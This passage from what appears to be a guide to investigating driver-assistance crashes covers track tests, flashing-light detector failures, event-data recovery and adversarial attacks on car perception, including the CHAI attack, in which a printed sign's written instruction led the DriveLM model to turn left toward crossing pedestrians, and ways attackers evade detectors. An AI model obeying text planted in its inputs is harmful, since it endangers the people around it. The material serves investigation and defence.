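A high OOD score shows that a scene is unusual for some model, but not that it causes a car to crash. Outsiders can test that by recreating the scene in either of two ways. They can film a similar scene and run public detectors on the footage as stand-in models for the car's own. Running the detectors costs little and gives a score for every frame. Outsiders can also drive the same model of car at a copy of the obstacle on a closed track. This tests the software that the manufacturer ships, but shows only whether the car warned, slowed or steered.

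### Designing the experiment

If an investigator suspects that the Tesla in Taiwan failed to detect the truck because the truck was lying on its side, they can test this by running a car of the same model, with Autopilot on, toward a dummy truck. The dummy lies on its side in some runs and stands upright in others, while the speed, lane, lighting, settings and software stay the same. The investigator should mix the order of the runs, because if all the upright runs were at noon and the rest at dusk, the fading light could explain any difference.

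Some runs also need an empty lane as a control. If the car brakes in the empty lane, it is reacting to something other than the truck, and its braking in the other runs is hard to interpret.

| Truck on its side | Upright truck | Empty lane | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits it | Stops | Drives on | The truck's unusual position matters |
| Hits it | Hits it | Drives on | The fault affects ordinary trucks too, as a rule against stationary objects would |
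| Stops | Stops | Drives on | The test has not reproduced the failure |
| Stops | Stops | Brakes | Something else on the track triggers the braking |

Real results are rarely this clean, because the same car can respond differently from one run to the next. If a car fails in 10% of its approaches, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for 10 runs and 95% for 29. If 10 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

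The investigator should also write down the software version before every session, along with the car's hardware and settings.

### Flashing lights and public detectors

Between January 2018 and January 2022, 16 Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Nobody has published a technical explanation. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed the investigation, focuses on Autopilot's failure to keep drivers engaged and does not explain why the software responded so poorly.

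In *PaniCar*, researchers at Ben-Gurion University and elsewhere tested whether flashing lights could partly explain the failure. They fitted a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights and filmed it through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran four public detectors on every frame: YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. The detectors' confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4 for YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In one pair of frames from the Tesla's camera, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

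Only the lights changed, so they are the obvious cause. The timing supports this. In a separate recording, the detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamps measured flashes at the same rate. With the lights off, the scores had no such rhythm.

The researchers got broadly similar results with a phone and six other driver-assistance cameras, including five dash cams that warn the driver but do not control the car. In an earlier version of the work, Feldman, Shams and colleagues called the effect EpileptiCar. Government Technology's *Can emergency vehicle lights confuse automated driving systems?* describes those tests as using dash cams bought online. The researchers also changed other factors one at a time. The results below are for Faster R-CNN with the lights on.

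| What changed | Effect on the confidence score |
|---|---|
| Daylight to darkness | The lowest score fell from 0.95 to 0.59 |
| Slower shutter | Wider swings |
| Higher light sensitivity (ISO) | Smaller swings |
| Frame rate, from 24 to 120 per second | No change |
| Colour of the lights | Similar wide swings for blue, yellow and red |
| Distance, from 3 to 30 metres | Highest average at 10 metres, lower when nearer or further away |

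Adding a tracker did not help. The researchers tried three, and none made up for the detections that Faster R-CNN lost.

The effect is convincing for these detectors, but the experiment is small. Each condition has 540 frames, from 15 seconds of video at the Tesla camera's 36 frames a second, but they all show the same car in the same place, so they count as one run. Also, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have reported the car in full darkness, where the score was 0.59.

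The lack of tests at longer distances is a bigger gap. The tests that varied distance stopped at 30 metres, which a car at 110 km/h covers in about a second. To avoid hitting a stopped fire engine at that speed, the car has to detect it from at least twice as far away, and the study has no measurements at that range.

Unlike a production car, a stand-in model also allows experiments with the training data. The researchers added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night pictures from a public driving dataset that had no such scenes, and trained three detectors further on the result. They then tested the detectors on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The share of detections with a confidence above 0.5 rose from 51% to 89% for YOLOv3 and from 71% to 91% for Faster R-CNN, but fell from 47% to 27% for SSD.

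The two gains fit the idea that flashing lights at night were unfamiliar to the original detectors, which had learned from everyday photographs. But the extra training also included tens of thousands of ordinary driving pictures, which may have helped on their own. The researchers don't report a detector trained on the same pictures without the flashes, so their results can't separate the two effects. Unfamiliarity also can't explain every miss. According to the researchers, the glare could completely hide the car in the picture at 30 metres.

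The researchers sent their findings to NHTSA and the manufacturers. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances. Tesla thanked them but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws. That may be a fair limit for such a programme, but the safety problem remains, because a police car with its lights on is ordinary traffic, even if an attacker could use such lights on purpose.

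The paper includes a disclaimer that Tesla's detector may behave differently from the public ones, so the real causes of the crashes may also be different. It also does not explain why the radar that many Teslas had at the time did not detect the parked vehicles.

### What the crash data add

The crash data only partly fit the flashing-light explanation. NHTSA found that forward collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and that automatic emergency braking acted in about half. In those cases some part of the car detected an obstacle, but far too late. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

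A score that keeps dipping below the threshold might delay the response in this way. A rule that discounts stationary vehicles until a collision is almost certain might also do so. PaniCar shows that the first explanation is possible for some detectors, but gives no reason to prefer it to the second.

NHTSA analysed in detail 143 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran into something in its path. If all 16 crashes are among them, they make up about one in nine, and flashing emergency lights are unlikely to explain most of the others. The 16 may have happened at emergency scenes simply because vehicles often stand in a live lane there. Finding out whether the lights add to the risk would require counts of how often Teslas on Autopilot pass stopped vehicles with and without flashing lights, which outsiders don't have.

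### Driving real cars at obstacles

A track test uses the car's own detector, so the result doesn't depend on how closely a public detector resembles it. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) rented three 2018 Model 3s from private owners in North Carolina and ran each one ten times through several tests. In one test, a car on Autopilot drove at 25 mph towards a mock construction site on a closed track. A solid yellow line marked a shift to the next lane, and beyond it seven traffic cones blocked the car's lane.

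| | Avoided the cones | Alerted the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 10 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 |
| Car 2 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Car 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A difference of ten to nil is not chance, but it is hard to say what caused it because Car 2 differed from the others in several ways. It had a newer computer, all-wheel drive and different software, which had arrived over the air the evening before its tests began. It had also charged at a fast charger about an hour earlier, and its owner said that Autopilot tended to misbehave for an hour or two after fast charging. The report's text and appendix are also inconsistent about which car was running which software version.

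Bauchwitz and Cummings also could not tell whether the two successful cars had steered around the cones or just followed the yellow line. Ten more runs with the line and no cones, and ten with cones and no line, would probably have shown which.

Another test shows why repeated runs matter. The lane markings ended just before a sharp bend, and the researchers noted where each car first asked the driver to take over. In five of its ten runs, Car 2 did so within about 50 metres of the start of the bend, but in the other five it went on for about 380 metres. A single run would have shown only one of these behaviours.

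The largest test of this kind has almost the opposite design, with many cars and few runs. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes how Dongchedi, a Chinese car-news platform owned by ByteDance, closed a motorway for several days in July 2025 and put 36 cars with Level 2 systems through six dangerous situations. The state broadcaster CCTV took part. According to EVMagz, the situations included sudden cut-ins, a stationary truck in unlit roadworks and a dummy wild boar that charged at the road.

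ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that two Teslas, a Model 3 and a Model X, came first with five passes each, and that no other car passed more than 80% of its tests. The Model X failed the roadworks test, according to ITC.ua's *Tesla prevents 216 accidents in a large-scale test of autonomous driving systems*. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) adds that the BYD Denza Z9GT and the Aito M9 failed three situations each, and that Xiaomi's SU7 passed only one. A list on TeslaMagz, a fan site, shows 13 cars failing every test they attempted.

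The figure of 216 crashes in some headlines is just 36 cars times six situations. It can't be a count of crashes, because the two Teslas alone passed ten times. There were probably fewer than 216 runs too, since TeslaMagz lists many cars as attempting only four or five of the six situations.

Each car seems to have faced each situation once. Dongchedi's follow-up test in city traffic suggests this, because *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* (Davidson, 2025) reports 26 cars, nine tests and 234 runs, or one run per car per test. A ranking based on single runs could easily change if someone repeated the tests. The overall result is more reliable because so many different cars failed.

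The test is less useful for diagnosis. EVMagz reports that most cars passed an ordinary emergency-braking situation, so their sensors and brakes were probably working, and something about the harder situations made them fail. But the roadworks combined darkness, an unusual road layout and a stationary truck. Any of these may have caused a car to hit the truck, and Dongchedi does not appear to have tested the same truck in daylight or without the roadworks.

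Official and semi-official test programmes control their conditions much better, but they mostly use ordinary targets such as cars and pedestrians. Euro NCAP, the European programme whose members include motoring clubs and insurers' research centres, isolated the effect of lidar by comparing two closely related cars. It had tested the Volvo EX90 with lidar and the Polestar 3 without it. The results were very similar, and Euro NCAP concluded that lidar had played no part in the Volvo's score. This is little evidence of how the cars would respond to an overturned truck, where lidar might well matter.

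Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) covers Level 2 systems in nine cars but focuses largely on whether drivers understand their role. According to Bauchwitz and Cummings, as of 2020 none of the protocols they reviewed, including those of NHTSA and the US insurers' institute IIHS, specified how to choose cars to reveal differences between individual vehicles.

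Amateurs also run track tests. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Swerves To Avoid A Sideswipe In This Test* (Nedelea, 2025) describes a group of YouTubers who rented a track to see how a Tesla would handle aggressive drivers.

### From the track back to the crash

The obvious objection to staged tests is that they are artificial. Dongchedi's results set off an angry argument in China, and iChongqing reports that Dongchedi said they applied only to the specific situations tested, not to the cars' overall ability. At Tesla, Elon Musk shared the video and boasted of the result, while Grace Tao, who runs the company's business in China, said rankings were not the point.

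This objection holds against using the tests to rank cars or estimate how often they crash. It has less force in a crash investigation, which is about one specific situation. The investigator has to show that the dummy resembles the real obstacle to the car's sensors. An inflatable truck may look right to a camera but reflect far less radar than a real one, so a car that relies on both sensors could hit the dummy even though it would stop for a real truck.

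Manufacturers can also object that the driver in a Level 2 car should have intervened, but that doesn't explain why the car didn't brake. To find out, a test driver has to wait until the last safe moment before intervening.

If the car repeatedly fails in a faithful copy of the scene, the investigator has shown that the failure is possible under those conditions. Whether the same thing caused the crash depends heavily on the control runs. Suppose the car hits the overturned truck in 90% of runs and an upright one in 10%. If turning the truck on its side never makes the car more likely to stop, the share of the failures that would not have happened with an upright truck is

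(0.9 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 = 89%.

If the car also hits the upright truck in 60% of runs, the share of failures explained by the truck's position drops to 33%, even though the car fails just as often in the copy of the scene. With ten runs of each kind, both percentages are very rough. They also apply to the real crash only if the system was on, the driver did not override it and the light was similar. A track test cannot establish any of these conditions.

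### When an update removes the failure

In late September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating the emergency-vehicle crashes, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update over the air. The update's stated purpose was to detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, then alert the driver and change the car's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). In a letter of 12 October, NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla that manufacturers have to file a recall when they find a safety defect, and asked which events had prompted the update.

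An updated car tested on a track to reproduce one of the earlier crashes has a response that the crashed car lacked. It may slow down for lights that the old version ignored, or fail because of a new fault introduced by the update. One of the 16 crashes, at Desert Center in California, happened in January 2022, after the update went out, but it is unclear from NHTSA's summary whether that car had received it.

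Anyone can download the same version of a public detector such as YOLOv3 years later and run it on the same frames. With production cars, the best evidence comes from comparing software versions. If a car with the old software keeps hitting the target and an otherwise identical car with the new software keeps stopping, the software change is very likely the reason.

A car with the old software may be hard to find. The three cars that Bauchwitz and Cummings rented went through three versions in 11 days of testing. An investigator who might want a track test should look for a car with the right version within days of the crash and ask its owner not to install updates.

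## Telling an unfamiliar scene from a deliberate attack

A track test can show that a particular object makes a car fail, but not whether somebody put it at the scene to cause the failure. If somebody did, the failure resulted from an adversarial attack, and the investigator may be dealing with a crime as well as a software fault.

An attacker tests many changes against a model and keeps the ones that cause errors. A crafted input can therefore fool the model very effectively while looking fairly ordinary, whereas a natural scene, such as the overturned truck in Taiwan, could fool it only by chance.

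An unfamiliar scene and a deliberate attack can sometimes produce the same image. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) treat the strange-pose experiment as a borderline case, since a person could turn an object to fool a model or the object could end up that way by accident. They call this a "boundary between intentions". An out-of-distribution (OOD) score can't measure intention, so the investigator has to infer it from the scene, the car and the people who had access to them.

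### What an attack leaves behind

*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles, separates attacks that change the physical scene, for instance with a patch on a road sign, from those that target a sensor directly with laser light, sound, radio signals or electromagnetic interference. Attacks on cameras mostly change the scene, while those on lidar and radar mostly target the sensor and are usually designed for an attacker who knows the system's inner workings. The review therefore treats changes to the scene as the more accessible threat.

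An investigator who arrives later may still find an altered sign or lane marking, which stays until somebody removes it, but a projected image disappears when the projector is switched off or taken away. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* describes research on projected images in which the attack takes a fraction of a second. A drone carrying the projector could be gone before the driver understood what had happened. People can easily tell such images from real objects by their distorted perspective and unnatural colours, so a dashcam recording might still reveal one.

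Other attacks would leave nothing on the road and be invisible to witnesses. *TwinIR* (2026) aimed one or two near-infrared lasers at a research vehicle's cameras to disturb the map that software builds from their images. The vehicle drove at no more than 10 km/h, and its computer only recorded the images, so the experiment could not show how a car would have reacted.

Evidence of an attack may also be on the car. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratches engraved on a camera's cover that shift a model's estimates of distance. Ordinary wear also scratches covers, so an investigator should photograph every cover before anyone cleans or replaces it.

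### The record on production cars

In an early successful attack, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-parts company Harman printed altered speed-limit signs that fooled a real car's sign recognition as it drove past (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019). They had no access to the car's model and had first expected fewer than 5% of such signs to work.

A larger test suggests that such results don't carry over to most cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published methods of hiding signs on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't name the cars but list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. They prepared each method on two public detectors, which gave six attacks for each kind of sign that a car could recognise. They repeated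 every attack three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs, but the other 28 combinations never worked. In the original papers, the same methods carried over to other models 51.6% of the time on average. With only three runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The overall result is firmer because the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 runs without a success.

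Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory for signs partly explains why the attacks failed. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for as little as one second, and still remembered it a minute after the researchers hid it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time. Memory makes attacks with fake signs easier, because the car has to detect the fake sign only once.

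However, memory can't explain why one car was vulnerable. Two attacks worked on Car 2, which had memory, while all six failed on Car 1, the only car without it.

These tests cover sign recognition, and a car that misses a sign doesn't necessarily crash. Ismail (2026) argues in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a car that misses a covered stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. That seems too reassuring for Level 2 cars, because Tesla had not designed the emergency braking in the car that crashed at Williston to respond to crossing trucks.

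Ismail's article describes a newer attack called CHAI, in which a sign carries a written instruction to the car. It targets models that read text in the scene to help decide how to drive. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, one such model. In one case, DriveLM turned left as the sign instructed, although people were crossing the road. The researchers tested the attack in simulations and on a miniature robotic car, and Ismail does not consider it a danger to existing vehicles yet. An investigator would find the attack easy to recognise because the instruction is in plain words.

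No public report appears to attribute a real crash to a physical attack on a car's perception system. This is only mild evidence that such attacks don't happen, because crash investigators may not look for them and some would leave no trace. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners, found that 84% of the participants who raised attacks as a concern did academic work, which suggests industry worries about them less. One participant expected autonomous vehicle security to get too little attention, "maybe only until the accident happens".

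### Searching the scene

The investigator should search for foreign objects or markings soon after the crash, before road crews clear the site. The investigator photographs the signs, road markings and nearby surfaces from the height of the car's cameras, then compares the photos with older street-level pictures. The road authority can confirm which changes it made.

An unexplained marking makes an attack more likely, but vandals also put stickers on signs for reasons unrelated to cars' software. If a prompt search finds no marking, that is evidence against an altered sign, but hardly any evidence against a projection or a laser. Morgulis and colleagues also designed their sign alterations in shades of grey, which they thought people might mistake for wear or sun damage. A worn sign near a crash is therefore worth keeping for tests, even if the wear looks natural.

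The obstacle's history can be more informative than the search. The truck in Taiwan had tipped over in traffic minutes earlier, so the truck itself could only have been an attack if someone had staged the accident on a busy motorway. This doesn't rule out interference with the Tesla's sensors, but the reports contain no sign of it.

A foreign image can also cause a failure without anyone intending it. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions a case in which Tesla's Autopilot braked hard for a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard. The billboard was only an advertisement, but it had the same effect as a fake sign.

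### Checking whether other cars failed there

If several cars of the same model fail at the same place, the cause is probably something that stays there, such as a confusing bridge or an altered sign. The date of the first failure can help to tell an unfamiliar scene from an attack. An attack is unlikely if cars have been failing there for years. If the failures began recently, the investigator should find out what changed on the road and whether the cars received new software around that time.

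Suppose instead that 200 cars of the same model, with the same software and the system on, passed in similar light without trouble. The chance of a failure on each pass there is then below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. This suggests that the cause was brief or that the crashed car had a fault. A brief cause could be a laser aimed at that car or a burst of glare.

Outsiders can look for such failures in owners' complaints and dashcam videos, but people rarely post a video of a car driving normally past a sign. Only the manufacturer is likely to have a count of the successful passes.

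### Removing the suspect feature

Feng and colleagues built a tool that removes objects from a recorded accident one at a time and replays the scene in a simulator to check whether the accident still happens. In one example, an open-source driving system called LAV stopped without warning inside a roundabout. When the researchers removed a red truck from the scene, the car drove on.

They then left the truck in place and changed the software's settings. LAV had estimated a probability of about 0.2 that it needed to brake, apparently because the truck looked partly like a red traffic light. LAV's braking threshold was only 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed did not.

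The tool needs the recorded positions of the car and the vehicles around it, and driving software that the investigator can run. Without these, an investigator can do the same thing on a closed track by driving a car of the same model past the suspect sign and then a clean one.

If removing the marking stops the failure, the marking contributed to it. This doesn't show that anyone intended it to, since removing the red truck also stopped the failure in the roundabout, and nobody had put the truck there to cause it. As a further control, the investigator can replace the marking in some runs with a plain patch of the same size and average colour, and in others with the same marking cut into pieces and rearranged.

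If the plain patch causes just as many failures, covering part of the sign is enough, and mud might have done the same. If only the original arrangement causes failures, an accidental cause becomes much less likely, unless the marking depicts something the car should react to. A picture of a stop sign, for example, would also lose its effect when cut up.

An attacker can avoid this test by using a natural weakness instead of an elaborate pattern. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (2026) reports that plain black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle, because repeated patterns interfere with depth estimation. A fence or a striped barrier might cause the same error without an attacker. The flashing lights in *PaniCar* are ambiguous in the same way. In such cases, an investigator cannot determine intent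 from the input alone.

### Comparing models and sensors

An attacker usually prepares an input on a particular model, so it may not fool others. Each of the two attacks that fooled Car 2 did so only when prepared on one of the two public detectors, and failed on the same car and sign when prepared on the other. If one model misses an object that several others easily detect, that is some evidence of an attack, though the miss may also be a quirk of that model.

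When every model misses the object, a natural cause becomes slightly more likely. Natural failures are often shared, as when YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled another model. But the sign-hiding attacks also carried over between models 51.6% of the time in the original papers, and *PHANTOM* (2025) reports strong transfer between detectors for pictures distorted to look right only from a certain angle. The two percentages would make a shared failure only about 1.5 times as likely for a strange pose as for an attack, and even that ratio is rough because they come from very different experiments.

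Comparing sensors can rule out some attacks. A printed pattern changes how a surface looks but should have little effect on the distances a lidar measures. If both the camera and the lidar missed a large object, a printed pattern alone is an unlikely cause. An outsider can scan the obstacle with a rented lidar to see whether the obstacle returns a normal number of points, but only the car's data would show what its own sensors received.

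Agreement between sensors doesn't rule out every attack. *SecureNN Design of Secured Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes a specially shaped object that camera and lidar both failed to detect in more than 91% of tests on industry-grade driving software. Sensors can also disagree without an attack, since glare can blind a camera without affecting radar.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) tries to identify attacks by their effects inside a test vehicle. It measures how far the controls deviate, how much computing the software does and how quickly it responds. The method could eventually help investigators recognise some attacks, but it needs detailed logs that outsiders rarely get.

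### Opportunity and motive

Someone could have put a sticker on a sign or otherwise altered it weeks before the crash, but a laser or projector had to be within sight of the car when it crashed. Security cameras and witnesses can therefore rule out a laser attack more easily than one with a sticker.

An attack also requires a suitable car to pass with its self-driving system on. This is easy to arrange for a driverless taxi on a regular route but hard for one particular private car. If the attacker didn't care whose car it was, the lack of a known motive is only weak evidence against an attack. For example, a prankster who has read about a published demonstration may have no connection to anyone in the car.

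Attributing a failure to a stranger's attack shifts blame away from the manufacturer and, at Level 2, from the driver. Neither is a neutral source for that explanation, so it needs support from evidence that neither controls, such as the sign itself.

### Software that looks for both

Some researchers have tried to build one detector for unfamiliar inputs and attacks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, said that they knew of no earlier detector that worked well on both. They scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class in the training data:

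distance = the smallest value of (**x** − **μ**ₖ)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**ₖ) over all classes *k*.

Here **x** and **μ**ₖ are the input's features and the class average, as in the cosine distance, and **Σ** describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by this variation makes even a small departure count heavily if the feature normally varies little. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input 5 away from the class average on only the first feature gets a distance of 25, while an input 5 away on only the second gets 0.25.

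Lee and colleagues computed this distance at several layers of the network and trained a small classifier to combine the results. They tested it on small pictures, not road scenes, with four kinds of attack. They measured the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked picture as more abnormal than a random normal one. Random guessing would score 50%.

On one network, the detector scored 91.6% against an attack called DeepFool when the researchers had tuned it on that attack, but 78.1% when they had tuned it only on a simpler one. Against another attack, the score fell only from 95.8% to 93.9%.

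The same detector, tuned only on attacked pictures, also flagged 98.1% of the natural but unfamiliar pictures in an unrelated photo collection, at a threshold that let 95% of normal pictures through. This is useful for a car, which should be careful in either case, but an investigator can't tell from an alarm alone whether the input was attacked or just unfamiliar.

The method has not carried over well to roads, where newer methods do far better. But the road benchmarks contain unfamiliar objects and no attacks, so good results on them don't show that a method can detect an attack.

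An attacker who knows the detector can look for a change that both fools the driving model and keeps the detector's score low. Fewer changes do both, but the attacker can often still find one. Morgulis and colleagues describe how Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, one of the four in the 2018 tests, as the basis for defeating many kinds of defence. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) calls the contest between attacks and defences "cat-and-mouse" and notes that defences are typically hard to prove secure.

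A low score from a well-known detector is poor evidence against an attack, because the attacker may have planned for that detector. The investigator has the advantage of acting second, and can use a detector that was unpublished at the time of the crash, which the attacker probably did not plan for.

### Weighing the findings

Since none of these tests decides the matter alone, the investigator has to combine them. Bayes' rule does this with odds:

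odds after a finding = odds before it × (chance of the finding if there was an attack ÷ chance of it if there was not).

Suppose the odds of an attack before anyone examines the scene are 1 to 1,000. The investigator then finds an unexplained sticker on a sign. If such a sticker would turn up after 50% of attacks but at only 1% of other crash sites, the finding is 50 times more likely if there was an attack. The odds of an attack rise to 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20, which is a probability of just under 5%, so an attack is still unlikely.

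Finding no sticker would have changed the odds of an attack much less. The chance of finding none is 50% if there was an attack and 99% otherwise, so the odds would have fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

Suppose the track test shows that only the sticker's exact pattern makes the car fail, and that this result is 30 times more likely if the sticker was a deliberate attack than if it was just unfamiliar to the car. Multiplying the earlier odds of an attack by 30 raises them from 1:20 to 3:2, a probability of 60%. This multiplication is valid only if each ratio takes the earlier findings into account. For example, a witness's report of the sticker adds almost no evidence, because the investigator already knew it was there.

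Even 60% would be a weak basis for accusing anyone. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) distinguishes "probable cause" in a crash investigation from the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal prosecution requires.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting odds, called the prior. The table applies the same factor of 50 to different priors.

| Odds of attack before the finding | Odds after | Probability after |
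|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 20,000 | 0.005% |

There is no established figure for the prior probability that an attack caused a crash. Past crashes can set an upper limit if someone checked them for attacks. If NHTSA would have noticed any attack among the 143 Autopilot crashes it analysed in detail, and found none, the share of attacks among such crashes is below about 2%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crashes without an attack, each examined closely enough to reveal an attack if there had been one.

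Investigators can also estimate the odds of an attack by dividing the rate of crashes caused by attacks by the rate of similar crashes from other causes. Suppose people in some country make three serious attempts a year, 1 attempt in 15 causes a crash, and other causes produce 200 similar crashes a year. Attacks then cause 0.2 crashes a year, so the odds that a given crash was an attack are 1 to 1,000. The 1 in 15 matches the share of combinations that worked for Wang and colleagues, but they only hid signs in a car park, so the share of attempts that cause a crash could be much lower. The number of attempts is a guess. Police records of people tampering with road signs or shining lasers at vehicles might improve it, though most of those people weren't trying to fool software.

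The prior should also fit the crash. A threat sent to a taxi company the day before would raise it greatly, while an obstacle with a well-documented innocent history would lower it. Investigators may reasonably disagree about the prior, so it is better to publish the factor of 50 separately, with its assumptions, and show the result for several priors.

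## Recovering the car's own record

Investigators can only estimate what happened inside the car from scene searches and track tests, but the car may have recorded some of it. In 2019, a Tesla hit a parked SUV in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a woman. Lawyers for the victims eventually recovered a record of what the car's software had detected, which ruled out an explanation that a bystander might well have chosen.

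A modern car stores data in several places.

| Record | Typical contents | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals and sometimes steering, for a few seconds before the crash | How fast was the car going, and did the driver brake or accelerate? |
| Infotainment logs | Phone connections, calls, locations | What was the driver doing? |
| Stored video | Frames from one or more of the car's cameras | What could the cameras capture, and was there glare or fog? |
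| Driving computer's record | Detected objects, planned path, state of each feature, sometimes radar data | Did the software recognise the obstacle, and did it request braking? |

Only the driving computer's record shows directly whether the car recognized the object. Stored video is the next best source, because an investigator can run public object detectors on it.

The simpler records can still mislead if they don't bear on why the car failed. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that at Key Largo, the infotainment log showed a 13-minute call to an airline that ended two seconds after the crash, and the front camera's video showed the car running a stop sign. Both are good evidence about the driver, but neither shows why the car didn't brake.

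### Speed and pedals

US regulations (Part 563) specify what a car's event data recorder must store, but don't require carmakers to fit one. The required data includes speed, accelerator or throttle position, whether the driver pressed the brake pedal, seat belt use, airbag timing and the change in speed during the impact. The original rule required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, and gave most carmakers until September 2027 to comply, so many cars now on the road record only five seconds. Recorder laws differ outside the US.

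At 110 km/h, the older recorder takes a reading every 15 metres over the last 153 metres, and the newer one takes a reading every 3 metres over the last 611 metres. A driver in the Taiwan crash should have been able to see the truck from roughly 220 metres, so an older recorder's data would have started only after the truck came into view.

Pedal data can settle some public disputes. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at 73 mph and hit a house, killing a woman inside. Kushner reports that the driver said Full Self-Driving was on, while Tesla's head of AI said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way. Tesla's claim can be checked against the recorder's accelerator readings.

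The recorder cannot show an OOD failure, because the data it must store do not include what the cameras or radar detected. If a car drives into an overturned truck at a steady speed, the speed record is the same whether the software missed the truck or recognised it and ignored it under a rule about stationary objects.

Even the readings the recorder does hold need checking. *Analysis of EDR Data*, an unsigned document in an NHTSA file, examines the recorder report from a Tesla that hit part of a garage in July 2019. The steering data indicated a right turn, but the yaw rate (how fast the car rotates) indicated a left turn. The analysis concludes that the steering data had the wrong sign, because a left turn also fits the sideways acceleration, the damage to the right front corner and the driver's testimony. That seems convincing, and anyone with the same model could check it by turning the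 wheel left and reading the signal.

The document is less convincing about the accelerator. The recorded pedal position dropped to zero about a second before the final impact, and the document suggests that the signal might not have come straight from the pedal sensor. Its only evidence is a delay between the pedal and the motor, which may be normal for that car.

### Copying the driving computer before switching it on

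When a Tesla like the one at Key Largo crashes, its driving computer gathers the relevant data into a package called a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car normally compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the mobile network, and Tesla's system unpacks it and distributes the files across its servers. Tesla can then produce an "augmented video", which overlays the camera footage with what the software was detecting and commanding.

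Part 563 requires carmakers to make sure a tool for reading the event data recorder is commercially available, but no such rule covers the driving computer. Tesla stores the snapshot in its own format, so an investigator needs either Tesla's help or a specialist who has worked out the format independently.

Switching on the car's computer can destroy evidence. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that shows where the file is, and the contents stay in memory until new data overwrites them. The computer writes new logs as it starts, and these may overwrite the deleted file's contents. Many memory chips also clear deleted blocks automatically while they have power. If a technician starts the computer in another car, it may also record data from that car.

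A forensic specialist therefore reads the memory chips directly, without starting the car's software, and copies every bit, including the space the computer marks as empty. The specialist then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the copy changes. Everyone works on copies, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that a copy matches the original.

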